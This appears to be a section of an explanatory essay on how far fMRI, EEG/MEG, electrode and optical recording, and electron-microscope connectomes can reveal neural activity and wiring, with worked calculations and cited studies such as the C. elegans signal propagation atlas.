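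A well-known estimate of how many neurons contribute to one voxel's value seems to be wrong. Logothetis examined the 300 most cited cognitive fMRI studies and found an average voxel of 55 cubic millimetres, which he said contains 5.5 million neurons, or 100,000 per cubic millimetre. But on the same page he gives the density as 20,000 to 30,000 per cubic millimetre, which would put 1.1 to 1.65 million neurons in the voxel. He may have mistakenly multiplied by the number of neurons under each *square* millimetre of the cortex's surface, which he gives as 90,000 to 100,000. His totals for synapses and fibre length in the voxel do follow from his densities by volume.

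Other estimates support the lower range. The cortex has sixteen billion neurons in about half a litre, or about 32,000 per cubic millimetre. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* (2025) uses about 16,000, and *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* (2019) gives an average of 40,000. At Logothetis's higher figure, a 2 mm voxel would contain 800,000 neurons and a 0.4 mm voxel would contain 6,400. At 20,000 to 30,000 per cubic millimetre, the 2 mm voxel would contain 160,000 to 240,000 and the 0.4 mm voxel about 1,300 to 1,900.

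| Voxel width | Volume (mm³) | Neurons, at 20,000–30,000 per mm³ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 27 | 540,000–810,000 | 3 tesla, Epp and colleagues |
| 2 mm | 8 | 160,000–240,000 | 7 tesla, fastest setting |
| 1.1 mm | 1.3 | 27,000–40,000 | 7 tesla, finest setting |
| 0.5 mm | 0.125 | 2,500–3,750 | 10.5 tesla, hippocampus |
| 0.35 mm | 0.043 | 860–1,290 | 10.5 tesla |

These counts are rough, especially for the hippocampus, whose tissue differs from the rest of the cortex. They also apply only to voxels at their original size. Many researchers blur the images to reduce noise, and Logothetis estimates that this often makes the effective voxel two or three times larger.

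### When opposite responses cancel

Suppose a voxel contains 200,000 neurons of two kinds, thoroughly mixed. Half prefer upward motion and half prefer downward motion. While a person watches dots move up, the first group fires eight times a second and the second group twice. When the dots move down, the rates swap. The average firing rate is:

upward: (100,000 × 8 + 100,000 × 2) ÷ 200,000 = 5

downward: (100,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 8) ÷ 200,000 = 5

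Every neuron has changed its rate fourfold, but the average is the same. If blood flow follows average firing, the voxel's value won't change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that this part of the brain doesn't respond to direction. If the two groups were in separate voxels, the difference would be obvious.

Real mixtures are rarely exactly even. If 55 per cent of the neurons preferred upward motion, the averages would be 5.3 and 4.7. That difference might be lost in the noise of a single voxel. But a program that compares patterns across hundreds of voxels, each slightly imbalanced, may be able to tell the directions apart. Researchers use similar methods to decode what people see and the gist of language they hear. Logothetis warns that two distinguishable patterns of voxels don't necessarily come from two populations of neurons.

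Another method relies on neurons responding less when a stimulus repeats. A researcher repeats a stimulus until the signal drops, then changes one of its properties. If the signal recovers, some neurons in the voxel are presumably sensitive to that property, even if the voxel also contains neurons that aren't.

The method can mislead, though, as it did in an experiment on V5, a visual area that responds more to moving things than to still ones. Electrode recordings in monkeys had shown that most V5 neurons respond most strongly to one direction of motion. To test for such neurons in people, researchers used an illusion: after someone has watched motion in one direction for a while, a still picture seems to drift the other way. The still picture produced a stronger fMRI response in V5 after one-way motion than after motion in both directions, which the researchers took as a sign of direction-selective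 neurons. But an illusion also attracts attention, which raises the BOLD signal. Logothetis reports that the difference disappeared when a later team gave people a second visual task to keep their attention equal across the two conditions. Human V5 may well contain such neurons, as monkey V5 does, but this experiment did not detect them.

### What smaller voxels leave unsolved

Finer fMRI scans have fewer neurons in each voxel, but they still measure blood. Capillaries, the smallest vessels, are about 0.05 millimetres apart, but they branch from shared arteries and drain into shared veins. Blood from an active patch can therefore change the signal in a vein some distance away. In the high-resolution images that Logothetis presents, the usual scanning method picks up strong signals from large vessels on the cortex's surface. A spin-echo radio pulse sequence suppresses much of this signal but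 is less sensitive. Once voxels are smaller than the area a vessel serves, shrinking them further shows the vessels in more detail, but not necessarily the neurons.

Ubaghs, Boehringer and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous single-cell calcium imaging of neuronal population activity and brain-wide BOLD fMRI*, compared neuronal activity directly with the BOLD signal. They built a microscope that works inside an MRI scanner and used it to watch 236 neurons in five awake mice while puffs of air moved the animals' whiskers. Neurons close to blood vessels often became less active as the local BOLD signal rose. Those farther away varied more, and the activity of many followed the signal. How well the scan reflects a neuron's activity therefore depends partly on the neuron's position relative to the vessels, which cannot be determined from a voxel value.

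In the same experiment, the light signal from the fine fibres and synapses between the cells reached 80 per cent of its peak in 0.2 seconds, while the BOLD signal took 1.7 seconds. In people, the BOLD response to a brief event peaks after about five seconds. A faster scanner takes more readings of this slow curve, but two neural events a twentieth of a second apart still produce curves that almost coincide. Researchers also cannot safely assume that the area whose signal rises first was active first, because blood vessels respond at different speeds in different places.

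It is also uncertain which neural activity the BOLD signal reflects. Logothetis and his colleagues recorded with electrodes in monkeys during fMRI and found that the signal matched the local field potential better than it matched spikes. This potential is a slow voltage that mainly reflects incoming signals and local processing. In some cases, the neurons near the electrode stopped spiking but the BOLD response was undiminished. The 2026 review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* likewise concludes that fMRI mostly shows the energy used by synaptic communication, not an area's output.

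Inhibition makes scans even harder to interpret, because silencing neurons takes energy too. Cats have a nucleus in the hearing pathway that one ear excites and the other inhibits. When researchers deafened one ear and played a tone to the other, the nucleus on the deaf side received only inhibitory signals, yet it used more fuel. In other experiments, inhibition lowered both metabolism and the BOLD signal. Excitation and inhibition can also rise together, which increases energy use while the area's output stays much the same. Logothetis attributes these ambiguities to the brain's wiring and does not expect better scanners to remove them.

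Drugs can also change the link between neural activity and blood flow. The Transmitter's *Psychedelics muddy fMRI results* describes a 2025 experiment in which a psychedelic altered this link by different amounts in different regions, and a drug that blocks serotonin receptors reversed the change. If a scan looks different after someone takes such a drug, the cause may be a change in the neurons or in the blood vessels.

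### When the signal and oxygen use disagree

Epp and colleagues tested whether a rise or fall in the BOLD signal reliably indicates a rise or fall in oxygen use. The main study had 40 healthy participants. In the arithmetic task, they completed sequences such as 33, 38, 48, where the gap grows by five each time and the answer is 63. Thirty of them also recalled events from their own lives and rested with their eyes on a cross. The researchers took ordinary BOLD images and measured blood flow by magnetically labelling the blood on its way to the brain. They measured blood volume with an injected contrast agent, and estimated the fraction of oxygen extracted from the blood using this volume and the rate at which the scanner's signal faded. They then used the equation above to calculate oxygen use in each voxel.

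In about 40 per cent of the voxels with a significant BOLD response, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to the signal. When the researchers compared arithmetic with the vowel task, estimated oxygen use increased in 69 per cent of the voxels whose signal rose and in 66 per cent of those whose signal fell, so the direction of the signal in a single voxel was almost useless for predicting the direction of oxygen use. It was more informative when they compared memory with the vowel task, where estimated oxygen use increased in 88 per cent of the rising voxels and 54 per cent of the falling ones.

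In one group of voxels, estimated oxygen use rose by 3.5 per cent during the memory task and 1.7 per cent during arithmetic, but the BOLD signal rose by 0.32 per cent in the first and fell by 0.29 per cent in the second. Anyone looking only at the BOLD signal would conclude that these voxels were active during the memory task and suppressed during arithmetic. Blood flow explains the difference. During the memory task it rose by 5.9 per cent, more than enough to supply the extra oxygen. During arithmetic it fell by 0.5 per cent, so the tissue must have taken more oxygen from each drop of blood, which left more oxygen-poor haemoglobin behind and lowered the signal.

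This explanation is physically plausible, and a standard model of the BOLD response allows for it, but researchers dispute whether it applies to anything like 40 per cent of voxels. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, a reanalysis of the data by neuroscientists in Hamburg, Leipzig and Berkeley, argues that the estimates of oxygen use are too noisy to give a reliable direction for most voxels. It found no statistically significant change in oxygen use across the group in 77.2 per cent of them. If oxygen use did not really change in those voxels, noise would determine whether each estimate was above or below zero, and about half the estimates would disagree with the BOLD signal. That would produce disagreement in about 38.6 per cent of voxels, close to the reported 40.

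The match is suggestive, but it does not settle the dispute. In comments published with the reanalysis, one reviewer objected that failing to detect a change does not show there was none. Another noted that the reanalysis selected voxels and calculated oxygen use differently from the original, and that Epp and colleagues had chosen their method to keep errors from building up. Independent noise would produce disagreement in at most half of the voxels, not in two-thirds of the falling ones. A small upward shift in all the estimates, whether real or a measurement error, could explain that excess. The original team repeated the experiment with ten people and better-matched voxel sizes and again found 40 per cent, but a repeat that uses the same method would share any bias in it.

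The averages are more reliable. Across all the voxels with a rising signal, Epp and colleagues found the expected increases in blood flow and oxygen use. Where the signal fell, they found no reliable decrease in either, and none of the nine regions with a falling signal showed a significant drop in oxygen use. Researchers already had trouble interpreting such falls. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* (2026) cites experiments in which the signal fell during inhibition and others in which it fell during large increases in neural activity, such as seizures. A falling signal is therefore weaker evidence of reduced neural activity than a rising signal is of increased activity.

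### EEG, MEG and the inverse problem

Two older methods detect the electric currents of neurons instead of changes in blood flow. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the tiny magnetic fields around the head. Both signals come from many thousands of neurons that lie in parallel and are active together. The signals reach the sensors almost instantly, so researchers can follow changes from one millisecond to the next. For example, they can see the brain begin responding to a flash of light well before blood flow changes.

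Finding where the signals come from is much harder. If researchers know the currents in the brain, they can calculate what the sensors should read. Working backwards from the readings to the currents is called the inverse problem, and it has no unique answer. Imagine three possible sources in a row, with strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, and two sensors above them. Each sensor picks up the outer source on its own side twice as strongly as the middle one:

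left sensor = 2*a* + *b*

right sensor = *b* + 2*c*

Suppose both sensors read 2. The two outer sources could each have a strength of 1 while the middle one is silent, or the middle source could have a strength of 2 while the outer ones are silent. Infinitely many mixtures of these two cases would give the same readings, so reading the two sensors more carefully can't tell us which one is correct.

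An MEG system might have 300 sensors and a computer model with 10,000 possible sources, which leaves at least 9,700 independent ways to change the sources without changing any reading. Adding sensors helps only up to a point, because even a complete record of the voltages on a conductor's surface is compatible with many different patterns of current inside it, as the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz showed in 1853. Statisticians would call the sources "not identifiable", meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well.

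Researchers get a single answer by adding assumptions. If they assume that only one source is active, it must be the middle one in the example. Researchers also often choose the pattern with the smallest sum of squared strengths, which makes all three sources equally active, at two-thirds each. Both answers fit the readings perfectly, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them, such as anatomy or a second type of scan.

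Combining EEG with fMRI helps because EEG gives the timing of brain activity and fMRI gives its location, but the two signals need not have the same origin. *The spatio-temporal mapping of epileptic networks* (2009) compared the methods in people with epilepsy. The fMRI response nearest to the source estimated from EEG was sometimes a fall in the BOLD signal, which could have come from inhibition around the source or from blood diverted to neighbouring tissue.

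### Imaging fibres, and imaging blood with ultrasound

Diffusion MRI maps the brain's long-distance wiring in a living person. It measures the movement of water molecules, which move more easily along a bundle of nerve fibres than across it. A program then joins the most likely directions from voxel to voxel to draw the routes of large bundles. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* calls the result indirect and probabilistic, because the scanner never detects an individual fibre. White matter has about 300,000 axons per square millimetre, so more than a million could pass through one face of a 2 mm voxel. In a cube of rodent white matter a tenth of a millimetre wide, *Unraveling the secrets of white matter* (2014) counted between 1,000 and over 13,000 axons. Where bundles cross, touch or fan out within a voxel, the program may connect the wrong ones. Diffusion MRI also can't show synapses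 or which way signals travel.

Functional ultrasound gives a finer picture of brain activity than most fMRI. It uses the echoes of sound waves to detect changes in blood volume. Bone weakens the sound, so researchers usually work through an opening in the skull. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*, a study of a brain area that helps control eye movements in monkeys, estimates that each voxel contains about 65 neurons, hundreds of times fewer than a typical fMRI voxel. But neighbouring voxels still share a blood supply, and the researchers could not tell how much of the similarity between them was due to the vessels and how much to the neurons.

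### What scans do establish

Logothetis rejects both the description of fMRI as a mind reader and the dismissal of it as a modern version of phrenology, the old practice of reading character from bumps on the skull. Despite these limits, he regards the mapping of the sensory and motor systems as meaningful beyond reasonable doubt. Scans located the human counterpart of V5, and they show that neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring patches of cortex. These findings depend on the location of a repeatable response, so they would hold whatever mixture of synaptic activity and spiking produced it.

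Scans can also show the whole brain at once, which no set of electrodes can do. Researchers used this whole-brain view to identify large networks such as the default mode network, a group of widely separated areas whose signal tends to fall during demanding tasks and rise when people recall their own lives. Epp and colleagues reproduced both the fall and the rise, though they question what the fall means. With voxels well under a millimetre, researchers can begin to separate the layers of the cortex. *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging* explains that in primary sensory areas, signals from the senses arrive mainly in the middle layers, and feedback from other areas ends in the inner and outer ones. A layer-by-layer scan could therefore suggest which way information is flowing, unlike an ordinary scan.

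Studying single neurons may be the wrong way to answer questions about large systems. Logothetis quotes the anatomist Valentino Braitenberg's remark that "it makes no sense to read a newspaper with a microscope", and suggests that voxels of about 0.7 by 0.7 by 1 mm, with an image every couple of seconds, might be best for most research. Such scans could show which areas take part in a task and how their activity varies together. They are much less useful for choosing between two accounts of how the neurons in one of those areas work. Logothetis thinks fMRI is an excellent source of hypotheses about neural mechanisms, but that testing them will usually require recording from neurons directly.

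## Recording individual neurons in living brains

Researchers record single neurons either by placing electrodes beside the cells to pick up their voltage, or by making the cells produce a protein that glows when they are active and filming them through a microscope. Electrodes can time a spike to within a fraction of a millisecond, but they reach few cells and kill some of the surrounding tissue. Microscopes reach far more cells, but usually record too slowly to separate one spike from the next. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found no species in which anyone had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once. The closest were the larval zebrafish, at about 80 per cent, and the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, at about half.

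### Electrodes

A spike briefly changes the voltage in the fluid around a neuron, and an electrode, a small metal contact, measures the change. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues estimate in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) that a neuron right beside an electrode produces a signal up to 100 times stronger than the noise, and that the signal falls to about 37 per cent of its strength with every 28 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of distance. Even the strongest signal therefore falls to the level of the noise at 28 × ln(100), or about 130 micrometres.

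In mouse cortex, a sphere with that radius contains about 800 neurons, but researchers can usually identify only one to three per electrode. Most of the others are too faint, and their spikes have similar shapes and sometimes overlap. A program has to work out which spikes came from the same neuron, a step called spike sorting. The speaker at a Stanford talk on large-scale recording said that different programs' results are often "alarmingly divergent".

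Neuropixels probes make sorting easier by placing many contacts close together. A standard probe is a silicon needle 10 mm long, 70 micrometres wide and 24 micrometres thick, according to UC San Diego's *Wired to Think*. It has 960 contacts, and the researcher chooses 384 to record from at a time. One neuron's spike often appears on more than a dozen contacts, and the pattern across them helps the sorting software tell that neuron from its neighbours. A single probe can record from every layer of a mouse's cortex and from the hippocampus below. Using a newer version, graduate student Anna Lebedeva recorded from some mice for more than 300 days, the Simons Foundation (2021) reported. *Ultra high density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings* (Ye, Shelton and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe with even denser contacts, which could detect signals from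 axons and better distinguish three types of inhibitory cell.

Most long-term implants that record single neurons in people are Utah arrays, small chips with about 100 stiff needles. Paralysed people have used them to speak through a computer. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) lists three studies that each recorded between 53 and 113 neurons with these arrays. Surgeons have also briefly inserted Neuropixels probes during brain operations. One study recorded up to 202 neurons this way, and another recorded an average of 54.

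Kaszás and colleagues measure the damage with the "butcher number", the number of neurons destroyed for each neuron recorded. One Utah array destroyed an estimated 23,040 neurons and recorded 80, which gives a butcher number of 288. For Neuropixels, the number is between six and nine in people and about five in a mouse. These are rough estimates based on the sizes of the probe and the surrounding zone where neurons die.

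Thin, flexible threads cause less scarring but are too floppy to push into the brain, so researchers usually attach each one to a stiff needle, which they withdraw after insertion. The needle does most of the damage. The Neuralink system that Musk (2019) described has 3,072 electrodes on 96 such threads. In the densest recording that Kaszás and colleagues found, 1,024 electrodes picked up 987 neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. That volume holds about 92,000 neurons, so the electrodes missed about 99 per cent of them, and inserting the threads destroyed at least 4 per cent of the tissue.

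### Calcium imaging

When a neuron spikes, calcium flows into it. Researchers can give the cell a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, then shine a laser on the tissue and film the glow. In mice they often use two-photon microscopy, in which the protein glows only after absorbing two infrared photons almost simultaneously. This happens only where the laser is focused, so any light that emerges must have come from that point, even if it scattered on the way out. The method works to a depth of just over a millimetre, roughly the thickness of a mouse's cortex. It usually requires a window in the skull, which can change the brain's temperature several millimetres down.

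The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, a little over 1 per cent of the neurons in the whole brain. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* notes that the microscope used for these recordings takes only about two images per second.

A zebrafish larva is easier to image because its brain is translucent and only 0.3 mm deep. Researchers illuminate one thin layer from the side with a sheet of light, photograph the layer from above, and move on to the next. Google Research (2025) and its partners used calcium imaging to record roughly 70,000 neurons in one larva. This method typically scans a whole zebrafish brain one to three times per second.

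Imaging at these speeds loses most of the information about when neurons fire. Suppose a microscope takes two images per second, and neuron A fires 20 milliseconds before neuron B. Both cells brighten in the same image, so a researcher can't tell which fired first, or whether A could have triggered B. A faster microscope would only partly help, because calcium takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to clear after a spike. When a neuron fires rapidly, the signals overlap and individual spikes become hard to count.

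### Voltage imaging

Voltage imaging replaces the calcium sensor with a protein that sits in the cell's outer membrane and changes brightness with the voltage across it. Like an electrode, it can show individual spikes, but it doesn't require inserting a probe into the brain.

The difficulty is collecting enough light. In larval zebrafish, the protein's brightness changes by only about 10 per cent, compared with more than 50 per cent for many calcium signals, and the camera has to take thousands of images per second. Random variation in the number of photons, *N*, gives each measurement a relative error of 1/√*N*. With 100 photons the error is 10 per cent, as large as the signal, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes 10,000 photons. Brighter illumination provides more photons but bleaches the protein sooner. *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy* (Böhm, Wang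 and Kawashima, 2026) describes how earlier researchers worked within these limits by recording about a dozen neurons in a single layer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, scaled this up more than a thousandfold. Their microscope refocuses by moving a mirror that weighs a hundredth of a gram. It scans 30 layers 200.8 times per second and covered about 85 per cent of the brain's volume. In four fish, the team recorded between 12,935 and 19,039 cells that a program had identified as neurons, up to about a quarter of the estimated total. They discarded many others because moving blood cast stripes across the images.

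When the researchers shone ultraviolet light at the fish, neurons in the optic tectum, a visual area, fired in a sequence that lasted about 200 milliseconds and generally ran from the outer edge towards the midline. Calcium imaging at three scans per second would have recorded the whole sequence in one scan. Even the new microscope lights each layer for only 40 microseconds in every five milliseconds, so two spikes in quick succession may look like one.

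| Method | Neurons at once | Speed | Reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropixels, mouse | Hundreds | Under a millisecond | Along a 10 mm needle | About 5 neurons destroyed per neuron recorded |
| Utah array, person | 53–113 | Under a millisecond | 1–1.5 mm | About 270–290 destroyed per neuron recorded |
| Calcium imaging, mouse | Up to 1 million | About 2 images a second | About 1 mm | Window in the skull |
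| Calcium imaging, zebrafish | About 70,000 | About 1–3 scans a second | Most of the brain | Fish held still |
| Voltage imaging, zebrafish | Up to 19,039 | 200.8 scans a second | 85% of the brain's volume | Fish held still; indicator bleaches |

### Physical limits

Marblestone and colleagues, including Konrad Kording and Dario Amodei, calculated what it would take to record all 75 million neurons in a mouse brain a thousand times per second. Every existing method fell short by orders of magnitude.

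Scattering is the first obstacle for microscopes. Visible light typically travels less than 200 micrometres through brain tissue before scattering, which blurs anything deeper than a few hundred micrometres. Two-photon microscopy uses infrared light, which travels further, but it needs intense pulses that heat the tissue.

The heat limit is easy to work out. Brain tissue can warm by about 2°C for a few hours without severe damage. Flowing blood carries away about 0.038 watts per gram of tissue for each degree of warming, and a mouse's brain weighs half a gram:

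0.038 × 0.5 × 2 ≈ 0.04 watts

A two-photon microscope has to send each neuron at least one laser pulse per image, and a pulse carries about 0.1 billionths of a joule. If we round the number of neurons up to 100 million, as Marblestone and colleagues do, a thousand images per second would require:

100,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.0000000001 = 10 watts

That is 250 times the limit. At two images per second, the same calculation gives 0.02 watts, which the brain could tolerate, so the heat is prohibitive because of the speed required. In practice, a neuron may need a dozen pulses per image. Much brighter indicators could reduce the total to about 0.1 watts. The brain takes two or three minutes to heat up, so a shorter recording could exceed the limit.

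Electrodes produce little heat if their amplifiers stay outside the skull, but they take up space. Marblestone and colleagues assumed, as a first guess, that a brain could tolerate losing 1 per cent of its volume to wires. If each electrode could distinguish ten neurons, recording every neuron in a mouse's brain would require 7.5 million electrodes. Their wires would fit within the 1 per cent if each were about 0.4 micrometres thick. Factories can make structures that small, so the team concluded that volume alone was unlikely to rule out this approach.

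Getting the data out of the brain is also hard. One bit per neuron per millisecond comes to 75 billion bits per second for a mouse. A realistic system would need more, since a single bit is seldom enough to distinguish a spike from noise. Wireless implants that sent this much data by radio would use too much power, though infrared light or ultrasound might work.

Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic in *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron*. They considered the strength of materials, electrical noise, heat and the space between cells, and concluded that rigid electrodes could record essentially every neuron in the cortex. Their design uses very thin diamond needles covered in contacts. The researchers were considering rodents and small primates, and thought that recording from the brainstem and spinal cord of a moving animal would require better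 flexible electrodes.

Kaszás and colleagues doubt that living tissue would tolerate the diamond needles Kleinfeld and colleagues propose. They calculate that if each electrode had its own wire and could distinguish only three neurons, the wires could be no more than 0.6 micrometres thick. Wires thinner than about five micrometres buckle as they are inserted, and because stiffness depends on the fourth power of thickness, a five-micrometre wire is nearly 5,000 times as stiff as a 0.6-micrometre one. Putting many contacts on each needle allows thicker needles, but these can damage the tissue. In one experiment, just 16 carbon fibres, each seven micrometres thick, left visible scarring and stretched the neurons nearby. Kaszás and colleagues therefore consider it highly unlikely that thousands of rigid needles could record most of the neurons in a region. For now, their objection is stronger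 than the case for the diamond needles, because it draws on what implants have done to brains, whereas nobody has tested the needles at the proposed scale.

### Doubling every seven years

In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. They predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, finds that this has largely come true. The trend may have sped up. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) cites a later analysis by Stevenson that put the doubling time at 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions. However, the Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven years for the past five decades.

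It is tempting to extend the trend from today's record of a million neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain:

log₂(86,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 16.4 doublings

16.4 × 7 years ≈ 115 years

A doubling time of 4.5 years would give 74 years. But the calculation combines a seven-year doubling time from electrode recordings with a starting point of a million neurons from calcium imaging. Starting from the 1,000 or so neurons that electrodes can record gives 26.4 doublings, or about 185 years at seven years each.

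The number of neurons recorded also does not show how often each one is measured. Zanichelli and colleagues instead multiply the number of neurons by the number of measurements per second, which they cap at 200. By this measure, recording 19,039 zebrafish neurons 200 times per second produces more data per second (3.8 million measurements) than imaging a million mouse neurons twice per second (2 million).

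The million neurons were also in the outer millimetre of a mouse's brain, and a human brain is nearly 3,000 times larger. Researchers can't routinely cut windows in healthy people's skulls or add genes to their neurons. The exponential trend will continue only if engineers keep finding new methods, and the limits on heat and tissue damage suggest that current methods will stop improving well before they can record 86 billion neurons. A new kind of sensor could also make progress faster than the trend. The 115-year estimate is useful mainly for showing how large the gap is.

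Recording twice as many neurons doesn't necessarily double understanding. Stevenson and Kording tested how well they could predict one neuron's spikes from those of the other recorded neurons. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so going from 100 to 200 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. They expected accuracy to level off once a recording included most of a neuron's inputs.

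### What a complete record of spikes would leave out

Even if researchers overcame all these limits and recorded every spike in a brain, they still wouldn't know the strengths of its synapses, whereas they can read the corresponding weights of an artificial network from its file. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and neuron C fires just afterwards. C might get all its input from A, all of it from B, or half from each, and the record of spikes would be the same. More recording would help only if A and B sometimes fired separately. Otherwise, researchers would have to make A fire alone and see whether C responded. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings are often not enough to determine the parameters of a brain model.

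Recording spikes also captures only a neuron's output. Its inputs arrive on branching fibres called dendrites, where they can cancel one another or set off local electrical events that never reach the cell body. A glass electrode attached to a single cell can measure voltage changes too small to cause a spike, but according to *Optimizing Strategies for Developing Genetically Encoded Voltage Indicators*, researchers can do this in only a handful of neurons at a time.

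Böhm and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why a neuron's inputs matter. Zebrafish in a virtual-reality tank learned to adjust how hard they swam as the researchers changed how far each stroke seemed to carry them. Voltage imaging showed that certain serotonin-releasing neurons paused when a fish began to swim, then rebounded more strongly if the fish saw that it was moving. The spikes alone could not explain the pause or the rebound, so the researchers used other glowing proteins to detect the chemicals arriving at the cells. An inhibitory chemical peaked during swimming, and an excitatory one peaked just before the rebound. When the researchers destroyed the nearby inhibitory neurons, both the pause and the rebound weakened.

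Such sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemicals that modulate neurons. Researchers who record only spikes could see a circuit behave differently on two occasions without knowing that the level of one of these chemicals had changed in between.

Even with all these measurements, nobody could return the brain to an earlier state and run it again. Neuroscientists usually repeat the stimulus instead and average the responses over many trials. This shows how the neurons typically respond, but not what would have happened on a particular trial if a single cell had stayed silent.

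## Wiring diagrams of whole nervous systems

Spike recordings leave out the connections between neurons, but researchers can map these in dead tissue, where overheating no longer matters and the work can take years. The resulting map, or connectome, is the closest thing a brain has to an artificial network's weight file, but researchers mostly need other sources to learn how each neuron responds to its inputs.

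### Slicing, imaging and tracing

Most connectomes come from electron microscopes, because synapses are too small to see clearly with an ordinary light microscope. Technicians treat the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph each slice. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron through the stack, much as someone could follow one wire through a cable by looking at cross-sections.

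The software can lose track of a thin fibre, which cuts a neuron in two, or join two neurons that merely touch. A single false join can give a neuron thousands of connections that belong to another cell, so people have to proofread the tracing. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron.

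Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first complete one, of a worm, to about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects. They also think newer tracing software makes so few errors that proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain now costs about as much as imaging it.

The images take up a lot of space. At a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, a cubic millimetre contains 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, points. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, so at two bytes per point the total is:

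500 × 10¹⁵ × 2 = 10¹⁸ bytes

This is one exabyte, about 640,000 times the size of the Kimi K3 download. A human brain would need more than 2,000 exabytes. The finished list of connections is far smaller, but producing it requires the images.

Expansion microscopy may be a cheaper way to get wiring diagrams. Researchers infuse the tissue with a gel and make it swell evenly, so that a light microscope can distinguish details that were too close together. In mouse cortex, this has given a resolution of about 20 nanometres, enough to trace densely packed neurons. Light microscopes can also detect labelled proteins that help identify the type of synapse, whereas electron microscopes provide very little of this information. In early tests, researchers have also given neurons protein "barcodes" that let software match up fragments of the same neuron. X-ray microscopes can image much thicker pieces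 of tissue, but so far they have resolved individual synapses only under specialised laboratory conditions.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

The millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, most of which probably signal with graded voltages instead of spikes. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a map of their roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between cells) and 2,000 contacts with muscles. The work took 15 years. They traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens because their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, couldn't handle the task. The map combined parts of five animals, including a larva and a male. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms and found that some synapses differ even between worms with the same genes.

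The map did not quickly lead to a working model. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl, but its neurons send signals to its body without receiving any back. Biologists had measured only a few of the ion channels that control voltage in the worm's cells, so the modellers estimated others from data on other species. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, includes sensory feedback and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. No model reproduces the worm's whole range of behaviour, which also includes learning, sleeping and searching for mates.

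In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues directly tested how well the wiring predicts where signals go. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds a laser stimulated one neuron while a microscope filmed the others in the head. Using 113 worms, the team measured signalling between 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 (6 per cent) passed a strict statistical test for a reliable response.

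Pairs with a direct connection were more likely to pass than pairs without one. But many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response, and some pairs responded strongly when the wiring suggested that almost nothing should happen. Signals can also travel through intermediate neurons, so the researchers built a simulation that included every route in the connectome. They used synapse counts for the strength of each connection, and gene activity to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They then scored the predictions:

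R² = 1 − (total squared error of the predictions ÷ total squared error of always guessing the average response)

A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The wiring-based model scored below 0. When the researchers let a program choose the best strength and sign for every connection in the map, without adding new connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate outside synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals normally, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. A neuron called RID is the clearest example. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron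 that the wiring-based model predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. The researchers also found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in normal worms but reliably did not in the mutants. These pairs are candidates for signalling without wiring.

Some of the mismatch may have other causes. The simulation relied on assumptions about how fast neurons respond, and the worms were immobilised during the recordings. Even when free, these worms moved at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Neuropeptides may travel less effectively in larger brains. But the directly connected pairs that did not respond are a problem for the wiring diagram regardless of the simulation's assumptions. The measured signals also predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the synapse counts or the simulation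 did.

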